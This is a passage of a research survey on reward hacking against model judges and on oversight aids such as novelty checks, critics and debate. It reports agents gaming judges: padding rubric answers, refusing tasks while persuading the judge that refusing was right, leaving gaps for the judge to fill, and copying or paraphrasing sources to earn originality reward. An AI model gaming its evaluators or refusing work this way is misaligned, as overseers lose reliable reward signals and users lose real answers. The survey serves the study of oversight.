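The judges made ordinary mistakes. In about a third of them, a criterion had two requirements and the judge gave credit to an answer that met only one. In about a fifth, the judge gave credit to an answer that was merely on the right topic. The weak judge made roughly seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same, so a better judge seems to make the same kinds of errors less often. A judge may also accept an answer's claims about its own quality. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that answers that simply claimed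 to be correct received high scores, which fell when the answers were regraded.

Mahmoud and colleagues then tested the rubric itself by having the three checkers compare answers from the agent trained with the strong judge against answers from the untrained model. The checkers preferred the trained agent on 85.8% of medical questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

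The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a warning. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. Longer answers met more criteria and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues present this as a correlation rather than a proven cause, and they trained only one agent in each condition.

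*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a larger gap on medical questions and traced much of it to how the points are added up. After training, a small model's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on doctor-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. One of these criteria is whether the answer clearly states that the patient needs emergency care. When told that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

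When the score is a sum, reminders to drink water can make up for a missed emergency. The researchers showed this by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and rescoring them. Naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points on average, and deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by 0.9.

The proposed remedy groups related criteria and gives credit only if an answer meets every criterion in the group. Suppose a group has three criteria and the agent meets each of the first two 20% of the time, independently. Meeting the third then earns the group's points only 4% of the time, so an easy criterion no longer earns credit on its own. Grouping the original criteria, without changing their wording, recovered about a third of the loss. A fuller version, which also voids a group's credit for faults such as delaying urgent care, reached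 36.8 on the doctors' criteria and 35.0 on the detailed ones. That is still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Shortening the answers by 42% made almost no difference, so length alone does not explain the fall.

### When the second judge is fooled too

These studies mostly use a better model's judgments as a substitute for the truth. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, show how this can go wrong. They chose one capable model as the "gold" judge, trained smaller models to imitate its scores from 0 to 9, and used those models to train agents.

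Some of the small judges gave a score straight away. Agents trained with these judges eventually earned close to the maximum score from their own judge, while their gold scores rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

Other small judges had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning to reason at length before scoring. With these, the gold scores kept rising too, slowly at first and then steeply after 700 to 1,000 steps. But when Liu and colleagues read the outputs of the most successful agent by that measure, they found that it was refusing to do the tasks and surrounding each refusal with text that persuaded the judge that refusing was right. It used this strategy throughout the more than 100 outputs they inspected. The gold judge was still fooled after they rewrote its instructions to warn against the strategy.

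The trick also worked on a different judge model, GPT-4.1. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, the agent beat the reference model about 90% of the time. It ranked above Gemini 2.5, even though it was a small model and was not doing the writing.

A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of outputs did not predict any of these results. A judge that used a rubric and scored without reasoning first agreed with the gold judge slightly more closely than a reasoning judge did (89.7 against 89.3, where 100 is perfect agreement). Yet agents trained with the reasoning judge won the gold judge's approval, while those trained with the rubric judge lost it. Perhaps the reasoning judges had learned the gold judge's blind spots along with its reasoning, so the same outputs fooled both.

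A simple model of the judge's score makes the difficulty clear. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the score as true quality plus bias plus random noise:

B(*x*, *y*) = U(*x*, *y*) + *b*(*y*) + ε.

Training can raise the score by raising true quality, U, or the judge's bias, *b*. If a second judge with bias *b*′ scores the same output, subtracting the second score from the first cancels U and leaves *b* − *b*′ plus some noise. Comparing two judges can therefore reveal only the biases they do not share.

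*Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge's scores with a stronger judge's every 20 training steps. It points out that a fixed bias, which makes a judge too generous or too harsh by the same amount every time, cannot make the stronger judge's scores fall while the training judge's scores rise. Scores that diverge in this way are therefore good evidence that the agent is exploiting the training judge. Scores that rise together may reflect better work or a weakness that both judges have.

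For the same reason, the experiments cannot show how often this happens in ordinary training. Researchers choose a judge they know to be weak, or a task with an answer key, so they can show that the judge's scores diverge from the actual quality of the output, and when. Without an answer key or a better judge, the training records would look the same whether such divergence was common or rare.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They let the agent write answers with the rubric, then measured how probable those answers were for the same agent without it. This probability rose and fell with the checkers' scores, and it peaked within 100 steps of them in all four main runs. Developers could use it to decide when to stop training. But because the measure uses the rubric as its target, there is no obvious way for it to detect what the rubric leaves out.

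### Judging prose

The training that damaged medical answers in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* seemed to improve writing. The small model's score on one writing benchmark rose from 49.2 to 64.6. Two model judges without a rubric almost never preferred the untrained version's writing, although they had preferred its medical answers in about 66% and 94% of comparisons.

Several other studies report gains in creative writing:

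- *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025) used a model judge that gives each text a 0 or a 1, and reports that more than 92% of the trained model's texts were excellent on each of three measures.
- *RLMR* (2025) combined a reward for writing quality with a check on whether the text follows instructions, and human evaluators preferred the result to that of simpler rewards.
- *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) trained a reward model for stories that explains its preferences in words.

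These gains may be real, but a high score from a model judge is weak evidence until someone has read the texts. A story has no answer key, and the agent that refused to write anything also scored very well on a creative-writing benchmark.

More direct evidence that some models judge writing oddly comes from Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. He asked OpenAI's models to rate, out of ten, the literary quality of variations on three plain sentences about a man who walks down a rainy street and sees a surveillance camera. According to *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP published in The Star, every model from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 consistently rated nonsense higher, even with reasoning features switched on. One highly rated text included the words "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent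 hum".

Heilig had published a similar experiment in August 2025. Afterwards he noticed GPT describing some of his phrases as a "literary experiment", and suspected that OpenAI had taught the model to recognise them. If so, the training would correct how the model judged his examples, but might not change the taste behind those judgements. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Cambridge, replied that human readers may not be very different, but agreed that such a bias leaves processes with little human oversight open to exploitation.

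Heilig tested judges but did not train an agent on their ratings. If an agent trained by such a judge ever produced these phrases, it would receive more reward for them than for plain prose.

*Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) compared model judges with people who had read passages closely and marked the expressions they found novel and those that made no sense in context. It scored the models by F1, which reaches 100 only if a judge finds every marked expression and flags nothing else. GPT-5 scored about 41 on novel expressions, against about 10 for random guessing, and about 13.5 on senseless ones, against 2.3 for guessing. Such a judge can recognise some novel expressions but misses most of the senseless ones, so it would be a poor check on an agent that produces both.

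Human readers can also like hollow writing. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) note that people in controlled studies often rate AI-made works above human ones, even though the AI works can seem generic. They argue that training leads models to produce kitsch. In their experiment, readers found AI stories kitschier than human ones, once the analysis accounted for what each reader meant by "kitsch". This fits the idea that training selects for easy appeal, but the experiment compared finished stories and did not vary the training.

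### Rewarding originality

The simplest reward for originality counts how many short sequences of words in a text do not appear in a large collection of texts. *Death of the Novel(ty)* found that language models tend to produce senseless expressions when this count is high, so an agent could raise its reward by writing nonsense. It could also reword someone else's essay, because new wording raises the count even when the ideas are copied.

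Agents learn to copy when copying earns reward. In *SAGE* (2025), an agent had to rewrite search queries to get better results from a search engine. The original queries already worked well, so the agent soon learned to return them unchanged. The researchers stopped this by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the output was identical to the input. They could detect the copying because they knew the source would be the input, but a copy with one word changed would not have triggered the penalty.

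*Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) came closest to rewarding original ideas. The agent received a research question taken from a published paper and proposed a way to answer it. A model judge compared the proposal with that paper's abstract and gave a reward of 1 if the central idea matched and 0 otherwise. Salimi and colleagues chose this reward because models are better at recognising similarity than novelty. They used only papers that appeared after the agent's training data ended, so the agent could not have memorised the answers.

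The agent got around the judge by leaving a gap where the idea should have been. The judge, which could see the abstract, filled in the idea while reasoning and then gave the agent full marks. After trying more than fifty sets of instructions for the judge, the researchers replaced it with a panel of three model judges that discuss each case. On 177 proposals that experts had labelled, 15% of the single judge's positive verdicts were wrong. The panel gave no false positives, but it recognised only 30% of the true matches.

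Experts then rated ideas for 30 open research questions on a five-point scale. Average novelty was 2.83 for the untrained model and 3.43 for the trained one, while feasibility fell from 3.29 to 3.13. Part of the novelty gain may come from selection, because the trained model wrote ten ideas for each question and selected one as the most novel, while the untrained model's ideas went through no such selection.

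The reward in this study measured agreement with an already published idea, not novelty, so an agent with access to the paper could have earned the full reward by restating it. The ideas seemed new to the experts who rated them, but the study's main text describes no search for earlier work containing the same ideas. Goel and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving judgements of novelty to human researchers.

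None of these studies rewarded an agent for originality and then checked whether it had copied. Nobody seems to have run the experiment that Christiano's example suggests, although it would need no new technique. Researchers could add unpublished essays to an agent's training texts, hide them from the judge, reward the agent for writing essays that the judge considers original, and count the arguments it borrows from the unpublished essays as training goes on. A second run, with a judge that can search those essays, would show how much of the copying depends on the judge's ignorance.

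## Experiments: can people and software find the source of a borrowed idea?

In ordinary use, an overseer who suspects borrowing has to find the idea's source, whereas researchers who plant the sources in an experiment already know what to look for. Several studies have measured how often people and software succeed. Most of them use AI-written research proposals and papers, which are supposed to be new and whose possible sources are mostly online.

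### Scoring novelty and hunting for a source

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, paid 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one research proposal each, and had an AI agent write proposals on the same topics. The agent looked up related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed near-duplicates, expanded the remaining 200 or so into full proposals and ranked them. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style, so that 79 expert reviewers could judge them without knowing whether a person or the AI had written each one. On a ten-point scale for novelty, the AI proposals averaged 5.64 and the human ones 4.84.

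Reviewers used a form to judge whether each idea was creative and different from existing work. They were encouraged to search online and to count everything posted before July 2024 as existing. Many did search, since 80 of the 298 reviews linked to an earlier paper to explain why a proposal was not new. But reviewers also had to score feasibility, likely effectiveness, excitement and overall merit, and they spent an average of 32 minutes on each review.

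Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to presume that each of 50 AI-written research documents was plagiarised and to look for its source. For 12 of the 50 documents (24%), the experts named a source that the document had copied or heavily borrowed from, and the source's authors confirmed it. The figure rises to 36% if unconfirmed claims are included.

These results are compatible because a reviewer who has to give a score can fairly give a six after a reasonable search finds no earlier version, while an expert who has to name a source keeps looking.

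Still, 50 documents is a small sample. Even if they were drawn at random from everything such systems write, finding 12 cases means the true share could be anywhere from about 14% to 37%. The instructions may also have raised the figure, because someone told to presume plagiarism will mistake some resemblances for borrowing. Confirmation by the source authors only partly guards against this, since people tend to overestimate how much others have borrowed from them.

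Gupta and Pruthi did not include a control group of human-written proposals or documents known to be original, so we don't know how many of those the experts would have judged plagiarized, or how much their suspicion affected the results. The 24% figure could just as well be too low, because the experts may have missed some sources. The documents also came from models that are now about two years old, so the figure is weak evidence of how often current systems borrow.

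High novelty scores also held up poorly once the ideas were carried out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 experts each spent over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned proposal, written by either a human or an AI. Reviewers judging the finished projects blind scored the human ideas higher on many of the measures.

### "Semantic Resonance"

One AI proposal from the 2024 study shows how a source can escape three competent reviewers. Its title is "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", and it describes a way to estimate how unsure a language model is of its answer. Gupta and Pruthi traced it to a paper from May 2023, *Generating with Confidence*, by Lin, Trivedi and Sun. The two methods line up step by step:

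| Step | Lin and colleagues | The AI proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sample several answers to the same question | Generate five solution attempts with different prompts |
| 2 | Score the similarity of every pair of answers | Have the model judge how well every pair of attempts agrees |
| 3 | Build a graph with answers as nodes and similarities as weights | Build a "resonance graph" with attempts as nodes and agreement as edges |
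| 4 | Compute uncertainty from the graph | Compute a "resonance score" from the graph and convert it to uncertainty |

In Lin and colleagues' version, the last step in effect counts how many different meanings the answers have. One of their measures is

U = Σ max(0, 1 − λₖ),

where the λₖ are the eigenvalues of the graph's normalised Laplacian, a matrix that records how strongly the nodes are connected. Three answers that all mean the same give 1, and three unrelated answers give 3. Two answers that are half similar give about 1.33. The AI proposal suggests a different calculation for this step, based on how central each attempt is in the graph (it mentions PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages). It also aims at problems that take several steps of reasoning. A charitable reader could call it a variation on the earlier method, but it presents the graph as its own invention and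 does not mention Lin and colleagues.

All three reviewers gave it a 6 for novelty, which the form defined as reasonably novel and probably enough for a new paper. The reviewers knew some related work. Two compared it to self-consistency, an older technique also based on agreement between a model's answers, and the third linked to a related paper. The third had also looked for the same idea, "couldn't find" it, and singled out the graph and the use of its properties as the part that seemed new. Lin and colleagues had published that part more than a year earlier.

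Vocabulary probably explains some of this. Lin and colleagues write about similarity, graph Laplacians and spectral clustering, so a search for "resonance" would not find their work. As a safeguard, the agent itself compared each proposal with the ten most relevant papers it could retrieve, and dropped the proposal if a language model judged any of them equivalent. Together with a feasibility check, this removed about 1% of the proposals, but not "Semantic Resonance".

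### Recognising a copy is the easier half

Gupta and Pruthi also tested software, separating the task of recognising copying from the task of finding the source. When they showed language models a copied document and its source, the models recognised the copying about 89% of the time. When the models had to find the source through a literature search, the detection rates were 51% and 69%, and two other tools found nothing.

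If a model that has found the right source still recognises the copying 89% of the time, the search must have found the source in roughly 57% and 78% of cases. Failed searches therefore accounted for more missed copies than faulty recognition did. This matches Christiano's example, in which a good critic lacks only the source. A better critic, or a more capable model in the same role, would improve recognition, which already works fairly well. The bottleneck is *source retrieval*, which means searching a large collection for the documents a text was taken from.

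### Two hundred merged papers

PAN, a series of competitions in text analysis, tested source retrieval on its own in 2026. In *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026*, Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how the organisers imitated a cheat who wants a passable paper for little effort. They used four freely available language models to merge real scientific papers into new ones. A model combined the abstracts of two papers, cut the result to a third of its length, smoothed it so that it no longer read like a combination, and wrote a full paper around it. For three or four sources, the model merged the result with the next paper in the same way. Competing teams received 200 of these papers and had to find the two to four sources of each among 100,000 scientific articles.

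A competing system returns a ranked list of articles for each paper, and the organisers score the list in several ways. *Recall in the top ten* is the share of the true sources that are in the first ten articles. *Reciprocal rank* is 1 if the highest-ranked true source is first on the list, 1/2 if it is second, and so on. *nDCG* gives more weight to sources near the top and to sources that contributed more to the merged paper.

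The measures can differ widely. If a paper has three sources and a system ranks the most important one first but misses the other two, the system's recall is 0.33, its reciprocal rank is a perfect 1 and its nDCG is 0.73. Most systems often showed this pattern, finding the paper that the model had merged last and missing the two it had started from, whose traces had been rewritten more.

| System | Recall in top ten, main dataset | Mean reciprocal rank, main dataset | Recall in top ten, second dataset | Mean reciprocal rank, second dataset |
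|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team JLP (winner) | 0.854 | 0.976 | not run | not run |
| Fsu-AIGC-Detector | 0.657 | 0.892 | 0.797 | 0.793 |
| FosuAI | 0.630 | 0.935 | 0.775 | 0.774 |
| Plain keyword ranking | 0.577 | 0.832 | 0.550 | 0.570 |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.445 | 0.699 | 0.533 | 0.558 |
| Matching numbers | 0.170 | 0.321 | 0.087 | 0.087 |

Plain keyword ranking scores an article by the words it shares with the suspicious paper, with more weight on rare words. It beat a standard method that compares numerical summaries of the meaning of whole texts. Greiner-Petter and colleagues think this is because physics and computer science papers, which made up nearly all of the sources, are full of specialised terms that survive heavy paraphrasing.

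The winning team combined both approaches but searched for one sentence at a time. It also tried passages of up to ten sentences and whole documents, but single sentences worked best, probably because a single sentence tends to come from a single source. The team's top hundred results included 96% of all sources. FosuAI used only keywords and searched paragraph by paragraph, and that alone raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.832 to 0.935.

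#### How the organisers chose the papers

The selection of papers contributed to these impressive results. The organisers started with 1,000 sets of sources and got 898 usable papers. They dropped the shortest and had two language models score the rest on, among other things, how many searchable clues they contained, whether more than one source showed through, and whether the clues were spread over several sections. A third model used those scores to pick 50 papers for each of the four generators, and rejected papers that were too obviously stitched together. The remaining copies were neither blatant nor impossible to trace, which suited a competition, but a plagiarist has no reason to keep the sources traceable.

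Even so, every system failed on one paper. Its abstract is about digital health tools and mental well-being, but its sources are about turning stories into videos and about a type of image-recognition network. The model seems to have made it all up.

Greiner-Petter and colleagues built a second dataset without the traceability filter. They gave the most capable of their four models three papers, told it to write a new, original paper drawing on all of them, and kept all 543 usable results. The two better systems in the table that ran on both datasets found a larger share of the sources in this dataset than in the main one, but their mean reciprocal ranks fell. Some generated papers kept so much of their sources that the sources were easy to find, while for others the systems found little or nothing. The winning team had not submitted its code, so nobody knows how its system would have done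 on this dataset.

This dataset also raises a problem that better search cannot solve. The model could ignore a source or invent material, and the organisers could not say whether every paper still contained enough of its sources to count as plagiarism, so they kept the dataset out of the main competition.

#### From a competition to a library

Every paper in both datasets is a copy, so PAN did not measure how often systems raise false alarms. A retrieval system will return ten candidates even for a completely original paper, and someone then has to decide whether any of them is a source.

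The true source is also harder to find in a larger collection. If ten articles outrank it in a corpus of 100,000, about 10,000 would outrank it in a corpus of 100 million with the same mix of articles. A source that ranks far ahead of everything else may stay on top, but one that only just made the top ten will fall too far down the list to be noticed. The PAN papers were also full-length and made from the complete text of their sources, so they contain far more sentences to search with than a thousand-word proposal that takes only a method and renames it.

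### Measures that count overlap

The automated measures that take the least effort to run count new wording instead of searching for a particular source, and an agent can produce new wording just by paraphrasing. Some of them do not compare the text with earlier publications at all. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) computes the novelty of AI-generated hypotheses from the word pairs and triples that do not appear in the model's prompt, which consists of a question and background text. A hypothesis copied from a paper outside the prompt could therefore score very well.

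*LigBench* (2026) retrieves related papers through the search engine Semantic Scholar and converts their similarity to the idea into a novelty score. This score makes up 70% of the final figure, and a language model's own estimate makes up the other 30%. If the search misses the source, the measured similarity is low, so the copied idea gets a higher score.

Low overlap can even be a warning sign. In Times Higher Education's *AI-based fake papers are a new threat to academic publishing*, a journal editor describes more than 20 submitted manuscripts that turned out to be AI rewrites of published studies. They closely followed the originals' structure, methods and even figures, but had abnormally low text similarity. This is one editor's experience, so it doesn't show how common the practice is, and other editors have presumably missed similar rewrites.

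### Catching copies without rejecting new work

The studies above do not measure the false alarm rate, but *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) does. It tests the novelty checks that existing AI research systems use to decide which of their own ideas to pursue. All the checks used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much newer model than those in Gupta and Pruthi's tests, except for one that only compares words.

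To make the copies, Liu and colleagues took 95 papers from a 2026 machine learning conference that had appeared too late for the model to have seen them in training. They had each paper rewritten as a proposal in four ways. The lightest disguise changed only the voice, and the heaviest rebuilt the argument from a different theoretical starting point. At most 2% of the six-word sequences in a proposal could also occur in the original paper, so counting shared six-word sequences would rate all 380 proposals as almost entirely new. Each check then compared a proposal with up to 20 papers, including the source. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with the source removed, when a good check should let the proposal through.

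As examples of new work, they used 400 AI-generated ideas that matched nothing in a pool of earlier papers but matched something researchers published later. Rejecting one of these ideas is a false alarm if the language model that did the matching was right.

| Novelty check | Copies rejected (of 380) | Same copies rejected with the source removed | Later-published ideas rejected | Average reward for copying | Average reward for new work |
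|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues' filter | 380 | 359 | 96.0% | 0 | 0.03 |
| AI Scientist | 380 | 91 | 51.8% | 0 | 0.34 |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| AutoResearchClaw's word filter | 85 | 0 | 0% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% | 0.03 | 0.69 |

The last two columns use the earlier scores of 0.9 for a copy that passes the check and 0.7 for honest work, and anything the check rejects scores 0.

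Si and colleagues' filter caught every copy, but it also rejected nearly all of them when the source was missing, so most of its rejections did not depend on recognising the source. In their 2024 study, this filter and a feasibility check together removed only about 1% of proposals. The filter's rejection rate therefore depends heavily on the setup, and the newer model and the pools of closely related papers are two possible reasons for the increase.

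ClaimNov, Liu and colleagues' own method, breaks a proposal into two or three claims, finds the most similar claims in earlier papers, and has a language model rate from 1 to 5 how fully each earlier claim covers the new one. A stronger model then uses these ratings to decide whether to reject the proposal. It rejected 1.5% of the later-published ideas when given the ratings, and 11.8% when given only the closest abstracts. CoI-Agent's check performed about as well as ClaimNov, with no reliable difference between them once Liu and colleagues accounted for many of the test proposals coming from the same papers.

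Software comes close to solving the recognition part of the problem, at least on machine learning papers. But the experimenters had put the source into a pool of 20 papers, so the software only had to recognize it, which Gupta and Pruthi found to be the easier part of the job. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that one can learn little about retrieval from their fixed pools. The same model also wrote the disguises and judged them, which could have biased the results.

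Partial borrowing remained difficult to trace even in these small pools. Liu and colleagues collected 160 conference submissions for which a human reviewer had pointed to an earlier paper containing one of the contributions. They placed that paper among up to 19 others. Choosing the paper closest in overall meaning to the submission found the earlier paper 37% of the time, and ClaimNov's own ranking found it 21% of the time. In another test, they spliced one published contribution into each of 100 new ideas. Plain keyword ranking put the source paper first in 74 cases, probably because the spliced text stated the contribution outright.

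Other work from 2026 suggests caution about tests of this kind. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) reports that newer models remember some of the papers in RINoBench, a collection used to test judgements of novelty. A model doesn't have to search for a paper it remembers, so it can do well on an old benchmark but badly on newly published papers. Human opinions are also an uncertain standard. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) extracts remarks about novelty from conference reviews, but in some cases a human annotator decided that the extracted remark was not about novelty.

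### What these rates would do to an agent

In the calculation at the start, copying stopped being worthwhile once the overseer caught about 22% of copies. Gupta and Pruthi's 24% is the share of documents that the experts found to be copied. It can't be compared with that threshold because nobody knows how many copies the experts missed. The 51% and 69% from the literature search are catch rates, and both are well above the threshold. An overseer relying on the tools that found nothing would still give copies full reward.

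The table shows why a check can't be judged by its catch rate alone. ResearchAgent's check, with the pass mark Liu and colleagues chose, caught 89% of the copies. But it rejected new work even more often, so an agent would earn about nine times as much reward for copying as for an original idea. AutoResearchClaw's word filter caught 22.4% of copies with no false alarms, so copying and original work would earn almost the same reward.

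These rewards are illustrative. The scores of 0.9 and 0.7 are invented, and the threshold depends on them. The catch rates come from settings where the source was in the collection, and PAN used copies chosen because they could be traced.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a check like ClaimNov could serve as a reward for training AI research agents, since it does not penalize work that builds on earlier papers. ClaimNov caught 97% of the disguised copies, missing 13 of 380, but no agent had adapted these copies to evade the check. If the 13 share a feature that an agent can learn to reproduce, the catch rate will fall during training.

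## Experiments: critics, debaters and second models as aids to the judge

A second model can help a judge who misses flaws by pointing out errors in the agent's work or arguing against it. Researchers have tested this since 2022, mostly on summaries, code and exam questions, where someone other than the judge knows the right answer. The judge in these experiments sees the output and other models' comments on it, but not how the agent produced it.

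### Seeing a flaw and putting it into words

William Saunders's proposals for informed oversight relied on explanations and large penalties. He later helped to test a simpler aid at OpenAI. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model both to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to critique such summaries. Reviewers then received a text of roughly 2,000 to 4,000 tokens with a summary, and listed every flaw they could find. Some summaries contained a flaw that another person had planted and tried to make hard to spot.

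Reviewers working alone found the planted flaw 27% of the time. Reviewers who also saw eight critiques from the model found it 45% of the time and took about as long. They don't seem to have accepted the critiques blindly, because the people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of the aided reviewers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unaided reviewers'.

Saunders and colleagues used the same model to write summaries and critiques, so they could test whether it recognised flaws that its critiques left out. They compared how well the model generates answers, recognises flawed ones, and writes critiques that a person can confirm. To put these abilities on one scale, they had the model write two answers, used different methods to select one, and measured the quality of the answer each method selected. Picking at random measures generation. Picking the answer the model rates as less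 likely to be flawed measures recognition. Picking the answer whose critique a person judges less serious measures critique.

To apply this comparison to plagiarism, suppose half of an agent's essays are copies. A random pick from two essays is then original 50% of the time. If the agent recognises every copy, it can pick an original unless both essays are copies, which gives 75%. If it can name the source of only half its copies, an overseer relying on its critiques picks an original 62.5% of the time. The 12.5-point gap comes from copying that the agent recognises but cannot demonstrate to the overseer.

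The model was better at recognising flawed summaries than at critiquing them, and the gap did not shrink as models grew larger. A set of logic puzzles showed a gap in the same direction, while on addition and reading-comprehension questions the model's critiques were better than its recognition. When recognition is better, the model may have knowledge it doesn't put into words, which is the worry behind the work on eliciting latent knowledge. But Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might instead recognise the writing style of a careless author and rate the summary down without having found any flaw in it.

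### Critics trained on planted bugs

Saunders and colleagues trained their critic to imitate critiques written by people. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) instead used reinforcement learning to train a code reviewer called CriticGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. The contractors also tried to choose bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts, and then ranked several critiques of the altered program. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT.

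Planting the bugs gave the contractors something definite to look for in a critique. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics without planted bugs, the critics did far worse, probably because people agree less about which critique is better when they have no known bug to look for.

The human reviewers in the comparison had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per program. CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than they did. On programs with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the shorter length of the human reviews, and then to gaps in the reviewers' knowledge of particular software libraries.

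The critic also reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. Reviewers who edited its critiques caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. A critic that makes more claims catches more real bugs but also reports more false ones, and McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training. The balance matters because false accusations lower the reward for honest work.

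CriticGPT was also of some use outside programming. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training answers that one person had already rated "flawless", and asked people to recheck the answers where it reported a problem. In 24% of these cases, they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly low rating. Part of the difference arises because the critic chose which answers to flag, but an overseer can use those flags to decide where to look.

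McAleese and colleagues did not train a code-writing agent with the improved ratings. They assumed that better ratings would produce a better agent, but noted that consistent biases in the critic could prevent this. The experiments on fallible judges give some reason for caution, because a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of outputs poorly predicted what agents learned from that judge.

### Debating a story the judge cannot read

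Unlike a critic, a debater faces an opponent that can answer its arguments. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues measured how much this helps. Two copies of a language model read a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens and argued for different answers to a question about it. They could quote from the story, and software marked quotations that matched the text as verified. The judge, a person or another model, never saw the story and chose an answer after three rounds.

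For comparison, some judges questioned a *consultant*, a single model that argued for one answer. The researchers assigned it the wrong answer half the time.

| Judge | No help | Consultant | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Model judges who could read the story got about 92% of the questions right, so debate recovered roughly 60% of the accuracy they lost by not seeing it. Human judges were also more accurate when they were more confident. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were correct. Developers could therefore train on only the confident verdicts.

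Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were, for instance by having a model write up to 32 versions of an argument and using the one that a second model rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the debater with the right answer gained more from the extra skill, whereas more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. One would want to see this pattern before training debaters to win, though picking the best of several arguments applies much weaker optimization pressure than reinforcement learning.

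Much of the benefit of debate came from the verified quotations. Judges did worse when debaters could argue but not quote, and Khan and colleagues note that without quotations a debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer is right. When human judges got a debate wrong, it was most often because the honest debater had chosen weak quotations.

### Debate when nothing is hidden

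*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on nine tasks. In three of them, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, and debate again helped every judge except the weakest model. In the others, such as mathematics, logic and science questions, the judge had the same information as the debaters, whose only advantage was being more capable. Judges still did better with debate than with a consultant, but they did about as well answering the question alone. Of the two judges that were weaker than the debaters but competent enough to follow them, GPT-3.5 gained slightly from debate and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no reliable gain. A judge as strong as the debaters did worse with the debate than without it.

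This makes the 2024 results look more like evidence that debaters can pass on facts than evidence that argument helps a weaker mind judge a stronger one. Kenton and colleagues offer a milder reading, that developers train models to answer questions but hardly ever to judge debates.

They found a clearer benefit when the model chose its own side, as an agent in training would. A consultant picked the right answer to 84% of the text-only questions without a hidden article. Judges found the consultant about equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong, so rewards from such a judge give an agent no reason to prefer right answers. When an opponent argued back, judges accepted right answers somewhat less often and wrong answers much less often, which made the reward favour right answers.

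Two years later, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate without a hidden text on people who often started out wrong. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known points of science and technology, such as whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only funded exploratory research. The 507 human judges were not experts, and the researchers aimed for about half of them to start with a false belief about the general topic.

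Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a consultant barely changed it (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The gain from debate is large, but the judges were still wrong on more than two questions in five, which would make them a poor source of reward. The accuracy of a weighted vote among several people rose more, from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions the debaters had not discussed, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily be due to chance.

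Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Adding more model judges did not reliably help. In panels of similar judges that discussed the case, a minority with the right answer abandoned it more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected itself. In mixed panels, the opposite happened.

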